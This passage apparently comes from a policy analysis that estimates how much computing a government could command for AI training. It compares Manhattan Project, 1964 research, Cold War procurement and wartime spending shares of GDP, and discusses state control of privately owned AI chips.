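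How the spending is classified changes the headline numbers a great deal. The government's whole research plant budget was $16.9 billion in fiscal 2024. Hardware for an AI project with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $100 billion a year, six times as much. The budget office's long-run outlay series, in which federal research peaked at 2.2 percent of GDP, leaves out research plant, so most of this spending would not appear in it.

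Renting would have the opposite effect. Suppose the government buys machines for $100 billion and uses them for four years. It records the $100 billion as research plant, and only the running costs count as the conduct of research. If it instead trains the same models on similar machines rented for $30 billion a year, and the whole bill counts as the conduct of research, federal R&D rises by about 0.09 percent of GDP in each of the four years.

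A forecast that caps AI spending at the 1964 research share of GDP needs to count research plant and procurement, however an agency classifies the machines. Otherwise a government could exceed the cap by owning its chips.

### New public money or control of private machines

These shares all measure government spending, but the four largest technology companies plan to invest 2.3 percent of GDP in 2026, a larger share than federal research ever received. A limit on public spending therefore no longer limits the computing a state could use.

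A simple equation separates the two sources:

compute = a × (G + f × P)

Here G is the value of the machines the government pays for, P is the value of privately owned machines, f is the fraction of those private machines the government can direct to its own work, and a is the amount of arithmetic a dollar of hardware performs during a training run. Most forecasts based on historical budgets estimate G alone. Berg and Ho also include private machines, since their project pools private computing, but the shares of GDP in their formula measure only spending.

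Controlling even a modest fraction of AI compute would be very valuable. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal about $129 billion in 2026. That is 18 percent of what the four companies plan to invest that year, though not all of that investment buys AI machines.

By taking control of existing AI machines, a government could use far more compute than its budget implies, because the budget cost of control can be low. Suppose it took over $500 billion worth of machines for 100 days. If the machines last four years, 100 days is about 7 percent of their working life, so compensation for wear alone would come to $34 billion, or 0.1 percent of GDP. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions about chips in 2026, the run would perform about 1e29 operations. That is more than three years of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy under their formula. The cost to the economy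 would be much higher than $34 billion, because the owners would also demand payment for lost revenue and their customers would lose services they rely on. The machines are also spread over many sites, which makes a single training run harder.

A state has several ways to get this control. It can sign contracts for priority access, as any large customer might. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act, which Berg and Ho note it invoked more than 100 times during the pandemic. The Manhattan Project relied on a similar wartime priority rating. Levin and Maas mention secret support for private developers. They think that in an extreme case, where all the scientific questions have been answered, a state might have to do little more than reassign existing cloud computing.

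Belfield proposes a more gradual route, in which the United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies, begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well and eventually fold in the remaining large AI projects. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. His proposals for domestic regulation would also let governments stop companies that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of chips. This would give a state considerable influence over training runs it hadn't paid for. Belfield expected almost no company to be able to afford runs costing tens of billions of dollars. A few now can, which weakens the case for public money but leaves his case for shared control largely intact.

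Public spending also displaces private computing when chips are scarce. If manufacturers can't expand quickly, each additional chip the government buys is one that a company doesn't get. The government in effect gains control of computing power by outbidding companies, which pushes up prices but hardly changes the national total. Higher public spending adds much to that total only over several years, as new factories open.

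Private investment is useful evidence about that physical limit, because it shows that manufacturers can supply hardware on the scale of a few percent of GDP. It is much weaker evidence about what taxpayers would accept, because companies invest expecting customers to pay them back, while Congress has to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending.

### When each precedent fits

A single research project, at 0.4 percent of GDP a year, is the closest precedent for a government that wants one system by a certain date, pays for the machines itself and expects the need to end once it succeeds. The government must also know roughly what to build, because a large budget is of little use until it does. If the state relied mainly on companies' existing machines, it might need to spend less than 0.4 percent.

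The 1964 research total would suit a broader effort, in which many agencies funded AI for their own purposes over about a decade, starting new projects as old ones finished, and AI replaced much of the work the government now pays other scientists to do. If AI spending were instead added to today's research budget, it could reach only about 1.2 percent of GDP before the total matched the 1964 share of 1.86 percent.

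Weapons procurement is the better precedent if the state must run models at large scale and keep replacing them because a rival does the same. The ordinary Cold War peaks of 1.7 to 2.6 percent of GDP would then be more relevant than the Korean War's 5.5 percent, which included construction and came during active combat. Even 1.7 percent would be more than three times what the Pentagon now requests for weapons. The comparison would fit less well if companies provided the computing as a service and spread its cost over civilian customers, because the state would need to own far fewer machines.

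Total war is a suitable precedent only if the country is fighting for its survival, or believes it soon will be, and the government has taken control of much of the economy. The government must also be able to finance the effort. In 1944 federal receipts were 20.5 percent of GDP and outlays 42.7 percent, so the government borrowed more than half of what it spent. Debt held by the public rose from about 44 percent of GDP in 1940 to 106 percent in 1946. It was already 97 percent in 2023, which would make borrowing on that scale riskier. For AI, the most useful parts of the wartime precedent are the conversion of private industry to state purposes and the building of new factories. These help in estimating how many chips a country could have after several years of mobilisation, but they do not justify using 37 percent of GDP in a formula for a training run three years away.
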